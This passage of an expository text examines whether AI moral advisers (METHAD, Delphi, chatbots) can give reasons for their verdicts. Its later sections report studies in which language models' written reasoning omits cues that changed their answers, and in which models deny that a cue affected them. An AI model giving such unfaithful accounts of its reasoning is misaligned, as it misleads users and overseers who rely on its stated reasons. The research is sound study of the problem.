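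The problem is worse when the system's advice conflicts with the person's judgment. Suppose a doctor has good but not conclusive reasons for operating on a confused patient, and METHAD returns 0.13. The score may reflect something she missed, or it may be wrong, and without reasons she cannot tell which. Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary, and that she would not be directly responsible for it, even though she is there to bear that responsibility. They also argue that if the advice had matched her judgment, it would have been pointless.

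Reasons would let her find the source of the disagreement. She and the system might differ about a fact, such as how confused the patient is, or about how much a fact matters. For instance, the system might treat the patient's earlier refusal of a similar operation as decisive when she does not. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations that give the role and strength of each reason. If the doctor were told only that the score would have been higher without the earlier refusal, she would still need to know whether the refusal counted directly against operating or merely cancelled a reason in favour, such as a relative's claim that the patient would want it.

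The argument is strongest where the system has more information than its user. Herbert's software might have detected a pattern in thousands of careers. With METHAD, the doctor enters the facts herself, so a disagreement must come from the weights, from how she answered the questions, or from something the questions leave out. The fixed sentence pattern described above would therefore give her much of what she needs.

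Two steps in the argument are open to doubt. When the system agrees with a doctor, its advice can still be useful, because a reliable second opinion can justifiably make her more confident. She may also understand what she is doing even when the system's reasons are hidden. If she followed METHAD's advice to give blood to a competent Jehovah's Witness who had refused it, she would be responsible for the transfusion whatever the system's weights were. However, the argument covers only decisions where the person's own reasons are not conclusive, so this example falls outside it. The argument applies better to requests for futile treatment, where METHAD agreed with the ethicists in only 60% of cases.

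### Accuracy in medicine and in ethics

Baum and colleagues concede that a doctor has good reason to follow a system without an explanation if it has been right much more often than she has. The philosopher Alex John London went further in 2019, arguing that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A patient who may have cancer would presumably choose software that finds more tumours over software that explains itself better. In his commentary on METHAD, the bioethicist Tod Chambers asks whether it matters how a person or machine arrives at the answer to a moral problem.

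Giving reasons matters more in ethics because accuracy there is harder to establish. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues compare METHAD with software that detects lung cancer in scans. That software learns from scans whose correct diagnosis doctors established later, including some in which radiologists had missed the cancer, so it can become better than radiologists. METHAD learns only from the verdicts of committees and ethicists, so at best it can match them. Matching them would still be useful at night or in an emergency, when no committee is available.

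Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that a system trained on the verdicts of many committees might do better than any single committee, because individual mistakes would tend to cancel out. Mistakes that the committees share would remain, just as SIROCCO would have copied the verdicts of a review board that was too lenient.

A second difficulty is that the training cases had fairly obvious answers. Tumours probably look much the same in new patients as in the training cases, but the weights that suit easy moral cases may not suit hard ones. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues mention Charlie Gard, a seriously ill baby, and ask whether a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life justifies three months of painful intensive care. They suggest using METHAD here less for its score than to show a committee which weights lead to continuing treatment and which lead to stopping, so that members could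 see exactly where they disagree.

London's argument depends on being able to check a result without knowing the reasons for it, as a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis made by software. Ethical decisions have no such independent test. According to Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, a decision is accurate if it fits the relevant values and gives each its proper weight in the case at hand. To find out whether 0.13 was the right answer for a particular patient, someone has to examine the reasons for and against treatment. METHAD's 75% is a good sign that it has learned something about how ethicists decide, but it can't replace that examination.

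### A woman who refuses a caesarean

Chatbots can give reasons for their answers, which METHAD does not. In his comparison, Meier discusses a test of ChatGPT, using GPT-4, that Rahimzadeh published with other colleagues in 2023. They described a woman 36 weeks pregnant and in active labour. The obstetrician finds a complication that could endanger mother and baby and wants to perform a caesarean section, but the woman insists on a vaginal delivery.

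ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. Meier accepts the ones on beneficence and justice but finds grave mistakes in the other two. ChatGPT repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her wishes would be ethically the same whether only her health was at stake or the baby's life as well. Meier thinks the need to protect the baby may outweigh her autonomy, whereas the need to protect her from her own choice does not. Many people would reject forced surgery in both situations, but anyone who wants to treat the two alike has to argue for it.

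Both systems had trouble with a patient's refusal. METHAD's developers discovered its mistake by comparing scores with labels. A careful reader could find ChatGPT's mistake in its text, although a tired doctor might have missed it in four fluent paragraphs. If METHAD had returned 0.6 for the caesarean, the obstetrician could not have told from the number whether it took the baby into account. Meier reports no METHAD score for this case. The program covers only the individual patient, so it is unclear how a user would enter a risk to someone else.

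ChatGPT did not recommend either course. It advised considering the interests of both mother and baby and weighing them against the other principles. The obstetrician presumably knew this already. Meier explains that companies often restrict their chatbots from giving definite ethical advice, and he sees no technical obstacle to their giving it. He also warns that later models may not share one model's faults, which matters here because the test dates from 2023.

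Even a flawless justification from a chatbot might not reflect what produced its answer. Meier notes this problem, and other researchers have tested for it directly. METHAD's weights do produce its score, but doctors have to work out for themselves what the weights imply for a patient.

Meier's ideal tool would combine a precise score with a justification in words. One way to build it would be for a language model to write the justification for METHAD's score. Unlike the care robot's speech module, the model would have to report what the map had calculated. For now, Meier would use both kinds of system to teach moral reasoning and leave real decisions to people.

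## Delphi: moral verdicts learned from crowds

Delphi, a research system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, learned from about 1.7 million examples of ordinary people's judgements on everyday behaviour, whereas METHAD learned from 69 cases that ethicists had decided. A user typed in a short description of an action and got back a few words, such as "It's rude", but, as with METHAD, no reasons. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi as an experiment. The researchers also put a demonstration online, which attracted more than four million queries.

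### What the crowd supplied

Delphi's training data came from existing collections of judgments about everyday situations, made by crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for pay. The largest collection took its situations from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Crowdworkers responded with rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

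There were far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements. The largest collection has about 292,000 rules of thumb, which the researchers turned into more than 970,000 examples by rephrasing them as questions and adding details of the situation. They also reversed rules automatically. For instance, the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings produced a second statement, that doing so is rude, which Delphi had to learn to reject.

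Delphi accepted two main forms of question. In free-form mode, the user described an action, and Delphi classed it as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual) and added a short phrase. In yes/no mode, the user entered a moral claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi returned agreement or disagreement, again with a phrase. A third mode compared two actions, but the researchers did not intend people to use Delphi this way.

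Some of the phrases look like rudimentary reasons. Delphi's phrase for cleaning a toilet with a wedding dress was "It's disgusting", and for mixing bleach with ammonia it was "It's dangerous". Each names a type of fault, which METHAD's 0.13 does not. But Delphi only predicts the words that would accompany such an action in its training data. In the smaller collections, the researchers derived these words from the labels, often by picking from a list they had written, so the choice between "It's bad" and "It's wrong" may mean nothing.

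### The scores of 2021

The paper's headline figure for Delphi is 92.8% correct judgements, the average of 91.2% in free-form mode and 94.3% in yes/no mode. The researchers tested Delphi on 1,000 examples in each mode that it had not seen in training. For each example, three crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's phrase was plausible, and the majority view determined whether it counted as correct.

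The paper compares this with 60.2% for GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The comparison exaggerates Delphi's advantage, because 60.2% is GPT-3's average score on a different task, choosing the right label without having seen any examples. GPT-3 reached 82.8% when it had 30 examples to imitate and crowdworkers assessed its phrases in the same way.

| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | Always choosing the commonest label |
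|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three classes | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Free-form, negative or not | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Free-form, phrase plausible | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Yes/no, agree or disagree | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Yes/no, phrase plausible | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because many of the false statements were automatic reversals of true ones, probably easy to recognise. A harder test used 259 situations that the researchers wrote by adding details to simple actions. Delphi got 88.7% of them right, compared with 75.4% for the better of two versions of GPT-3.

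These scores are now dated, because general-purpose chatbots have replaced specialised models like Delphi for most users. Chatbots answer a moral question with paragraphs of considerations. In a study covered by Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them, and they rated GPT-4's above people's on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* found that Americans considered advice from a later model, GPT-4o, slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the New York Times' ethics columnist. Newer models have since overtaken both models. The two studies measured how good the advice seemed to readers, who could not tell whether the reasons in it had produced the verdict.

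### Drums at half past twelve

Delphi's main strength was that its verdicts changed with details that plainly matter. It labeled mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing it to save a child okay, and killing it to please a child wrong.

Other changes made no sense, and Jiang and colleagues published several of them:

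- Practising the drums was okay at 12:00 and at 12:15, but rude at 12:30.
- Torturing a cat in secret was cruel, but torturing it "if others don't see it" was okay.
- Performing genocide was wrong, but performing it "if it creates jobs" was okay.

The researchers attribute mistakes like the last one to word associations. Creating jobs usually appears alongside good actions, so the phrase pushed the verdict towards approval.

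A drummer who asks Delphi only about drumming at 12:30 sees "It's rude", the same verdict she would get for mowing the lawn at night. The verdict on mowing fits a sound consideration, that the neighbours are asleep, but the verdict on drumming depends on a detail that should make no difference. She cannot tell this from the output, and she might well assume that Delphi had taken into account a reason she thought of herself, perhaps that small children nap after lunch. If the output had included the reason that people are asleep at 12:30, she would have spotted the mistake immediately.

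She could test the verdict by rewording her question. If practising at 12:15 is okay and at 12:30 is not, something is wrong, although she still won't know which verdict to believe. She would also have to be suspicious already and know which changes of wording shouldn't matter. The magazine Nautilus reported that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. The difference may be an accident of vocabulary, or it may reflect the fact that a cyborg is still partly human, and Delphi's answers are compatible with both explanations.

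A test of Delphi's biases shows that a verdict without reasons can be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by socioeconomic status. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. They think that the first wording led Delphi to reflect the world as it is. If so, a "no" might mean that poor people are often denied this right, or that they are not entitled to it, and the user cannot tell which. The paper lists explanations of Delphi's judgements among the questions for future research.

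### When a majority becomes a moral judgement

Soon after Delphi appeared, Talat and colleagues (2021) criticised the whole approach in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They objected to the training data and to the claim that it was diverse, but their most basic objection was to averaging people's moral judgements. These judgements conflict, as anyone describing a society would expect, but a person who has to decide what is right cannot merge two conflicting judgements into one by counting how many people hold each.

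Suppose 60 out of 100 crowdworkers think it is wrong to read a partner's messages and 40 think it is acceptable. A model trained on their answers will most likely output "It's wrong". This output leaves out the 40 who disagreed and turns a fact about those 100 people's opinions into a statement about right and wrong.

Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that Delphi is descriptive, and that its predictions of what people think are not claims that those people are right. They compared it to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They also rejected using Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice.

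This defence fits the researchers' intentions better than Delphi's output. They contrast the descriptive statement "people think abandoning babies is bad" with the prescriptive one "abandoning babies is bad", and Delphi's verdicts have the second form. A survey would report the percentage who disapproved and who the respondents were. The researchers acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the moral expectations of the United States in this century, but a user who sees "It's wrong" learns neither the percentage nor the country. They mention showing a range of opinions as an idea for future work, which would largely answer the objection.

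Their second reply is that conflicting judgements can be a good starting point. Many moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit each other. The initial judgements are bound to conflict. Rawls had also suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could look for patterns in many people's judgements, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of this idea.

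They are right that disagreement at the start does not rule out consistency at the end. But a person using Rawls's method has to ask why two judgements conflict and needs a reason to give one up. Delphi's training has no such step, and the researchers concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way these philosophical theories require.

### Three attempts at repair

To correct Delphi's mistakes, the researchers first collected more data. They selected 78,131 queries from the online demonstration, many of them about gender, race or other social identities, and had at least three crowdworkers check each of Delphi's answers. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the corrections. The rate of disagreement with the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.68% overall, and from 6.1% to 2% for groups defined by social and economic status. However, Delphi+ gave no more reasons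 for its answers than Delphi had.

ClarifyDelphi, which Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues presented in 2023, asks the user for missing context. Lying to a friend is usually wrong but may be acceptable if it saves the friend's life, so a useful question is "Why did you lie to your friend?" To learn which questions are useful, the system has Delphi judge the situation again with different possible answers to each question added. The reward for a question increases with the difference between the new verdicts.

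For example, Delphi might give the lie a 90% probability of being acceptable if the friend's life was at stake, and 5% if the liar wanted the friend's money. The difference is 85 percentage points, so asking about the motive earns a large reward. Asking what day it was earns almost nothing, because the answer barely changes the probability. These numbers are invented, and the real system uses a more complicated measure of distance than subtraction.

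The question shows the user that the verdict depends on the motive. If she tries both answers, she gets the beginnings of a contrastive explanation, since she can see that saving a life makes the lie acceptable and greed does not. But ClarifyDelphi doesn't state the principle behind the difference, and its rewards depend on Delphi's verdicts, including the bad ones. According to Delphi, killing a cute bear was wrong, but the verdict changed for an ugly one, so a question about the bear's looks could earn a high reward. Human evaluators found ClarifyDelphi's questions more relevant and informative than those of competing systems, which suggests that irrelevant questions like this are uncommon. A user who did get one would at least have a clue that the verdict was unsound.

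The third repair draws on Rawls, who later argued that moral theory has to combine popular opinion with principles of justice that correct it. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explored a hybrid that adds explicit moral constraints to the judgements learned from the crowd.

A constraint can supply a real reason. If a rule against killing overturned the verdict that genocide is okay when it creates jobs, the system could cite that rule faithfully, because the rule had changed the result. Where no constraint applies, as with the drums, the verdict would remain unexplained. Rules also bring back the difficulty that made the researchers start from examples. A simple rule against killing would forbid killing the bear to save the child, so somebody would have to write in the exception or decide when the crowd's judgement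 may override the rule.

### Competent, but not to be relied on

*Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, a 2023 conference paper, examined what people thought of Delphi after questioning it. Participants used either a humanlike robot or a web page to find out whether Delphi was morally competent and whether they could trust it. They rated both versions highly on moral competence, perceived morality and trustworthiness. However, they also found Delphi lacking because it could not justify its judgements, and they had little intention of relying on such a system in future.

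One possible reason people call an adviser trustworthy but don't want its advice is that they test it with questions they can already answer. The adviser seems competent when it gives the verdict they expect on, for example, whether it is wrong to steal from a friend. But people need advice mostly when they don't know the answer, and then they cannot check a bare verdict against their own. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It found that people's reactions to an AI system's moral verdicts depend on both their general attitude to AI and whether the verdicts match their own beliefs.

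The missing justifications may not fully explain users' reluctance to rely on Delphi. In four studies with over 2,600 participants, researchers at the University of Kent found that people trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones even when both gave the same advice. Some users might therefore have hesitated to rely on any machine, even one that justified its advice well. The Delphi study compared a robot with a web page, and neither gave reasons, so we cannot tell from it how much reasons would have helped. Other researchers have compared advice with and without reasons.

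### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

People accept most of what they know on the word of others, including train times and the boiling point of lead. Philosophers call this testimony and disagree about whether it works equally well for morality. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises ethical questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

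Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which Hills takes to be a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in similar cases. Eleanor can do none of this, so she would have to ask her friend again to find out whether eating an oyster is wrong.

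According to Hills, understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons and can justify it to others. Adults who can think a moral question through should therefore not take someone's word for the answer, though they may ask for advice if they then assess it themselves.

Defenders of moral testimony reply that people often have good grounds for distrusting their own judgement. Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that someone who is angry, inexperienced or personally involved may do best to ask a person with better judgement in such matters, and that asking can show a concern for acting rightly. David Enoch adds an argument from risk in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He imagines someone who tends to support his country's wars at first and later concludes that he was wrong, while a friend has been right from the start. If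 he trusts his own judgement over his friend's when another war is debated, he knowingly accepts a higher risk of supporting an injustice. His wish to work out the answer himself seems a poor reason for exposing other people to that risk.

Hills's argument applies easily to a machine that gives verdicts without reasons. The drummer who has read that playing at 12:30 is rude does not know whether it would still be rude on an electronic kit with headphones, or in a house without neighbours. She can ask Delphi about each case but will be no better at judging the next one. If a neighbour complains about the noise at 12:15, her only defence is that Delphi's verdict was "It's okay".

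Sliwa's and Enoch's arguments do not help Delphi much either, because they assume an adviser who is more reliable than the person asking. The friend in Enoch's example has a track record on the question at issue. Delphi's 92.8% comes mainly from everyday situations, and one of the collections leaves out divisive topics such as capital punishment by design. People usually want advice on harder questions, where crowds are more likely to be split. If the drummer is already annoyed with her neighbours, she can also keep rephrasing her question until she gets the verdict she wants.

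A better machine might give the same verdict however the user phrased the question, and might have a good record on hard cases, if anyone could establish one. Enoch's argument would then support following it, at least when a mistake would harm others and there was no time to think. Hills would still object that its users did not understand what they were doing. She would presumably let them treat its verdicts as advice, but a verdict without reasons gives them little to assess.

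Adding a reason to the verdict would not guarantee that the drummer understood it. She could repeat that drumming disturbs people who are asleep without realising that this doesn't apply when she drums with headphones. But she could check the reason against the facts, and at half past twelve in the afternoon she would probably find that her neighbours were awake.

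## Language models: fluent reasons that may not be the real ones

Today's chatbots supply the reasons that Delphi left out, though Meier warned that these might not reflect what produced the answer.

Suppose a hospital has one free bed in intensive care. A nurse describes two patients to a chatbot, a woman of 40 and a man of 70, and mentions that her supervisor would rather admit the woman. The chatbot recommends the woman because she is more likely to recover. If the supervisor had favoured the man, the chatbot might have recommended him because his condition is more urgent. Both are legitimate reasons, but the supervisor's preference would have decided the recommendation each time, and the chatbot's explanation would not have mentioned it.

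### Verdict and reasons in one text

The language model behind a chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. The chatbot produces both its verdict and its reasons this way.

If the model's text opens with "Admit the woman", the reasons that follow come too late to have produced that verdict. The model is continuing a text that already contains a recommendation, and the most likely continuation is a defence of it. The care robot's sentence also came after the decision, but here one network writes both the decision and the reasons.

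Users can ask for the reasons first, a technique known as chain of thought. Developers have also trained reasoning models, which write a long passage of thinking before they answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper on whether such reasoning is faithful, describes the order in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

reasoning ~ M(question)

answer ~ M(question, reasoning)

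The sign "~" means that the program draws the text at random from the probabilities that the model M computes. The second line shows why putting the reasons first does not make them faithful. The answer depends on the question as well as the reasoning, and the question contains the supervisor's remark, so the remark can affect the answer directly. It can also affect the reasoning, for example by making the model write at length about the woman's chances of recovery. In that case the reasoning does influence the answer, but it doesn't mention the remark that shaped it.

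### Planting a cue and looking for it in the text

Researchers test faithfulness by asking a question twice, once as it stands and once with a planted cue, such as a remark that favours one answer. They select the cases in which the cue changed the answer and check whether the text mentions it:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose text mentions the cue ÷ all changed answers

If a cue changes 200 out of 1,000 answers, and the texts for 50 of those 200 mention the cue, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the 800 answers that the cue didn't change.

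*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing this test in 2023. They gave models cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues influenced models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out such a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so apparent thoroughness was not a sign of honesty.

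Those two models are now old. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download and run. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appeal to the user's opinion, which most resemble the supervisor's remark. This was the second lowest rate among the six kinds of hint.

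Where a reader looks also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 answers that hints had influenced by where the hint appeared:

| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer. The nurse, who reads only the answer, would have missed it. An inspector with access to the thinking would have found it in about 88% of cases.

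### What the test can miss

The figures in the table come from a keyword search, which may count passages that mention a hint only to reject it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a second language model to judge each text, because a cue may appear in a final check without having influenced the reasoning. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

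*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The nurse's chatbot might have weighed the patients' chances of recovery, and the supervisor's remark might only have decided a close case. Its reasons would then be incomplete rather than invented. This is a fair point about what the rate measures, but the family of the man of 70 would still want to know about the remark.

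A model can also mention cues more often without its reasoning becoming more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, in this case to make its reasoning mention cues more often. The paper cautions that this may only draw attention to one particular cue. Reasoning that credits a cue the model did not use is unfaithful too, so the paper also measures how often the model used the cue and how often it did so without mentioning it.

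Results for one kind of cue may not apply to another. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model's reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so an auditor who planted only harmful hints would have judged its reasoning almost perfectly faithful.

Bowen Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that written reasoning can still reveal a lot about unsafe behaviour without accurately describing the model's computation. If the supervisor's preference appeared in the thinking only half the time, an inspector who read a hundred cases would still notice it, but the nurse, who has only one case, might not.

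### Cues that change moral choices

The questions in these tests have correct answers, which moral dilemmas often lack. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families which of two groups of people to save. The groups had one to ten members and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers presented each choice without a cue, with a cue for one group, and with the same cue for the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save", followed by the group's name.

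The cues shifted the rate at which models chose a group by 15 percentage points on average. On two other sets of questions, about social stereotypes and everyday dilemmas, the average shifts were 17.7 and 12.3 points. Repeating the questions without a cue changed the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose one answer 47% of the time without a cue. A single sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would do lowered this to 2% or raised it to 95%, depending on which group the sentence favoured.

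Some cues backfired. Given a choice between five young people and six old ones, DeepSeek normally saved the old. With a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six of eight runs.

The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them, and whether it had affected the choice. Where a cue had clearly backfired, 78% of the replies identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Those denials were not necessarily false. If a cue raises the rate of some choice from 50% to 65%, about 50 of every 65 such choices might have come out the same way without it, so a denial could be true in most of them. But someone who relied on the replies would conclude that the cue was harmless, when it had changed many of the choices. The replies varied by model. DeepSeek had few backfires on the choice between groups, and 92% of its replies in those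 cases acknowledged the effect.

Letting the models reason before answering weakened the influence of user preferences and emotional appeals but strengthened the influence of examples. The examples were three earlier choices that favoured a group despite its smaller size. It might therefore help the nurse to ask for reasoning if her prompt contains her supervisor's opinion, but not if it contains three of his past decisions.

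A model's justifications can change with the audience as well as with the verdict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to what the prompt suggests about the user's identity. Two nurses with different politics might get the same recommendation with different reasons, and at most one set of reasons could fully explain it.

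### High marks on Kohlberg's scale

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, examined the reasons language models give using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the first two stages reason about punishment and self-interest, people at the middle two about rules and what others expect, and people at the last two about abstract principles. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz has to decide whether to steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife.

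The researchers put this and five other dilemmas to 13 models and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models then assigned each response a stage, placing 86% at Stages 5 and 6. The paper puts the human figure at about 20%. Half of human reasoning is at Stage 4, compared with 10% of the models' responses. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

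Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally produces such reasoning. The scores are compatible with this but don't establish it. As the researchers acknowledge, developers train chatbots to produce answers that people approve of, and such answers tend to mention rights and human dignity, which also earns a high stage. The models that assigned the stages had similar training and may have scored answers higher for using the same vocabulary.

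The paper also claims that the models gave logically indistinguishable responses to different problems. Its evidence is that each model's stage scores barely varied between dilemmas, but similar scores do not prove identical reasoning. For example, one response might put the life of Heinz's wife above the chemist's property, and another might defend keeping a promise because cooperation depends on trust. Both could be scored at Stage 5 even though their arguments are different.

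The models' reasons mostly matched their choices, but some models repeatedly gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this moral decoupling, and it is the finding that bears most directly on stated reasons. The gap between reasons and choices was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

It is debatable whether a choice can have a stage. Kohlberg scored the form of a person's reasoning, not the choice. Someone may want Heinz to steal the drug because he would be lonely without his wife, or because a right to life outweighs a right to property, and these reasons belong to stages that are far apart. To assign a stage to the choice alone, a scorer has to decide what reasoning usually goes with it. Suppose a model gives a Stage 5 argument, based on the social contract, that Heinz should obey the law. A scorer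 who associates obeying the law with Stage 4 would count this as a mismatch, even though the argument supports the choice.

It would be better to test whether the reasons support the choice, regardless of stage. If a response argued that life always outweighs property and then advised Heinz not to steal, any careful reader could see the contradiction. But passing this test would not show faithfulness. The nurse's chatbot would pass, because a better chance of recovery does support giving the woman the bed.

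### Grading the argument instead of the verdict

Researchers have also begun to grade moral reasoning in more detail. The benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, from a friend's unappetising dinner to a research system that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote a total of 23,018 criteria, with a separate list for each scenario. A criterion may require the response to identify someone who would be harmed, explain a trade-off, or avoid recommending something illegal.

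Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good response should avoid. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100. In a simplified example with three criteria weighted +3, +2 and −3, a response that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third earns 6 of the 8 available points and scores 75.

The experts did not have to agree on the right decision. To check that the criteria were neutral, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios, and the two sets got similar scores. This addresses a problem with the tests of GenEth and METHAD, which counted agreement with ethicists' verdicts and so could not credit a well-argued minority view.

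The benchmark's main results concern the thinking that reasoning models write before they answer. Across 14 models, this thinking met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives lower averages. In a scenario about schools that use AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked that pupils who rely on the tutor may play worse in the next tournament. Skill in mathematics or programming did not predict a model's score.

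Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that large models may do more of the work internally and write less of it down. If so, a consideration missing from the written reasoning might still have influenced the answer, and the model would lose marks for not mentioning it. Developers of models such as GPT-5 also tend to release only a machine-written summary of the thinking, so the benchmark score is based on that summary.

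*MoReBench* tests how good an argument is, and an argument can be good without having produced the decision. If the nurse's chatbot covered both patients' chances, the urgency of each case and the duty not to discriminate by age, it might score well even though the supervisor's remark had produced the decision. Training a model on these criteria would also teach it to mention more considerations, whether or not it used them.

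### What neurons can reveal about a verdict

Researchers can also look inside the model. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which of a small model's neurons were unusually active on 54 moral prompts. They used the Transluce platform's machine-written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and generally counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "fairness" or "harm".

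About 5% of the listed neurons were related to ethics, whatever the type of prompt. The most active of these typically ranked third in activity for 31 versions of the trolley problem and ninth for the other prompts. Some of the most active neurons were related to the setting rather than to ethics. For example, when the trolley's switch was a laser sensor or a software command, neurons with descriptions related to that mechanism ranked near the top.

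Dasdan and colleagues reject the inference that the model gives more weight to lasers than to human lives, because a sound judgement about a medical dilemma presumably draws on medical knowledge, and a neuron can carry morally relevant information without a moral word in its description. They also had no non-moral prompts for comparison, so it is unclear whether 5% is high. The record combines activity from the prompt and the model's answer, so an ethics-related neuron may have been active only because the model was writing about fairness.

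The study cannot show whether any stated reason was faithful. The researchers analysed answers from different runs than the neuron records, so they could not compare a sentence with the activity behind it. More fundamentally, they observed the neurons without changing anything. Testing whether a neuron contributes to a verdict requires switching it off or altering its activity to see whether the verdict changes, just as an engineer could delete the care robot's phone charge. Dasdan and colleagues cite other studies that did intervene, including one by Yu and colleagues in which steering a model along directions associated with moral values changed its outputs. Even this shows only that the direction affects the output, and an explanation would also have to mention that influence to be faithful.

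### Training a model to use the right reasons

Another approach is to train a model on the reasons it should use. In constitutional AI, for example, a model learns to criticise its own outputs using written principles. An auditor can at least read the principles and compare the model's answers with them. But the model might learn to produce answers that fit a principle without using the principle to reach them, and then cite it because training also rewarded citing it.

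An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, rewarded both the choice and the wording of the reasons. They used dilemmas in which utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue ethics do not all favour the same action. In one, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had worked out that a utilitarian would kill him and that the other two theories forbid it. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each theory with this reward:

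reward = points for the choice + 0.3 for each keyword of the theory, up to 2

A choice that fits the theory earns 3 points, one that does not fit loses 1, and an unclear answer loses 3. An and Du capped the keyword points so that keywords could never make up for a wrong choice. Even with the maximum keyword points, a wrong choice earns 1 point, while a right choice without any keywords earns 3.

The cap works as intended, but the formula doesn't reward a connection between the words and the choice. If "duty" is one of the keywords, a model that spares the soldier earns the extra 0.3 for using the word, even if its argument doesn't depend on duty. This reward could produce a model that makes deontological choices and uses deontological language without the language affecting the choices.

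On 50 dilemmas kept out of training, the score for utilitarian choices rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontological choices from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement on the initial 0.586. These scores are not percentages of choices. If s is roughly the share of choices that fit a theory, the theory's score is:

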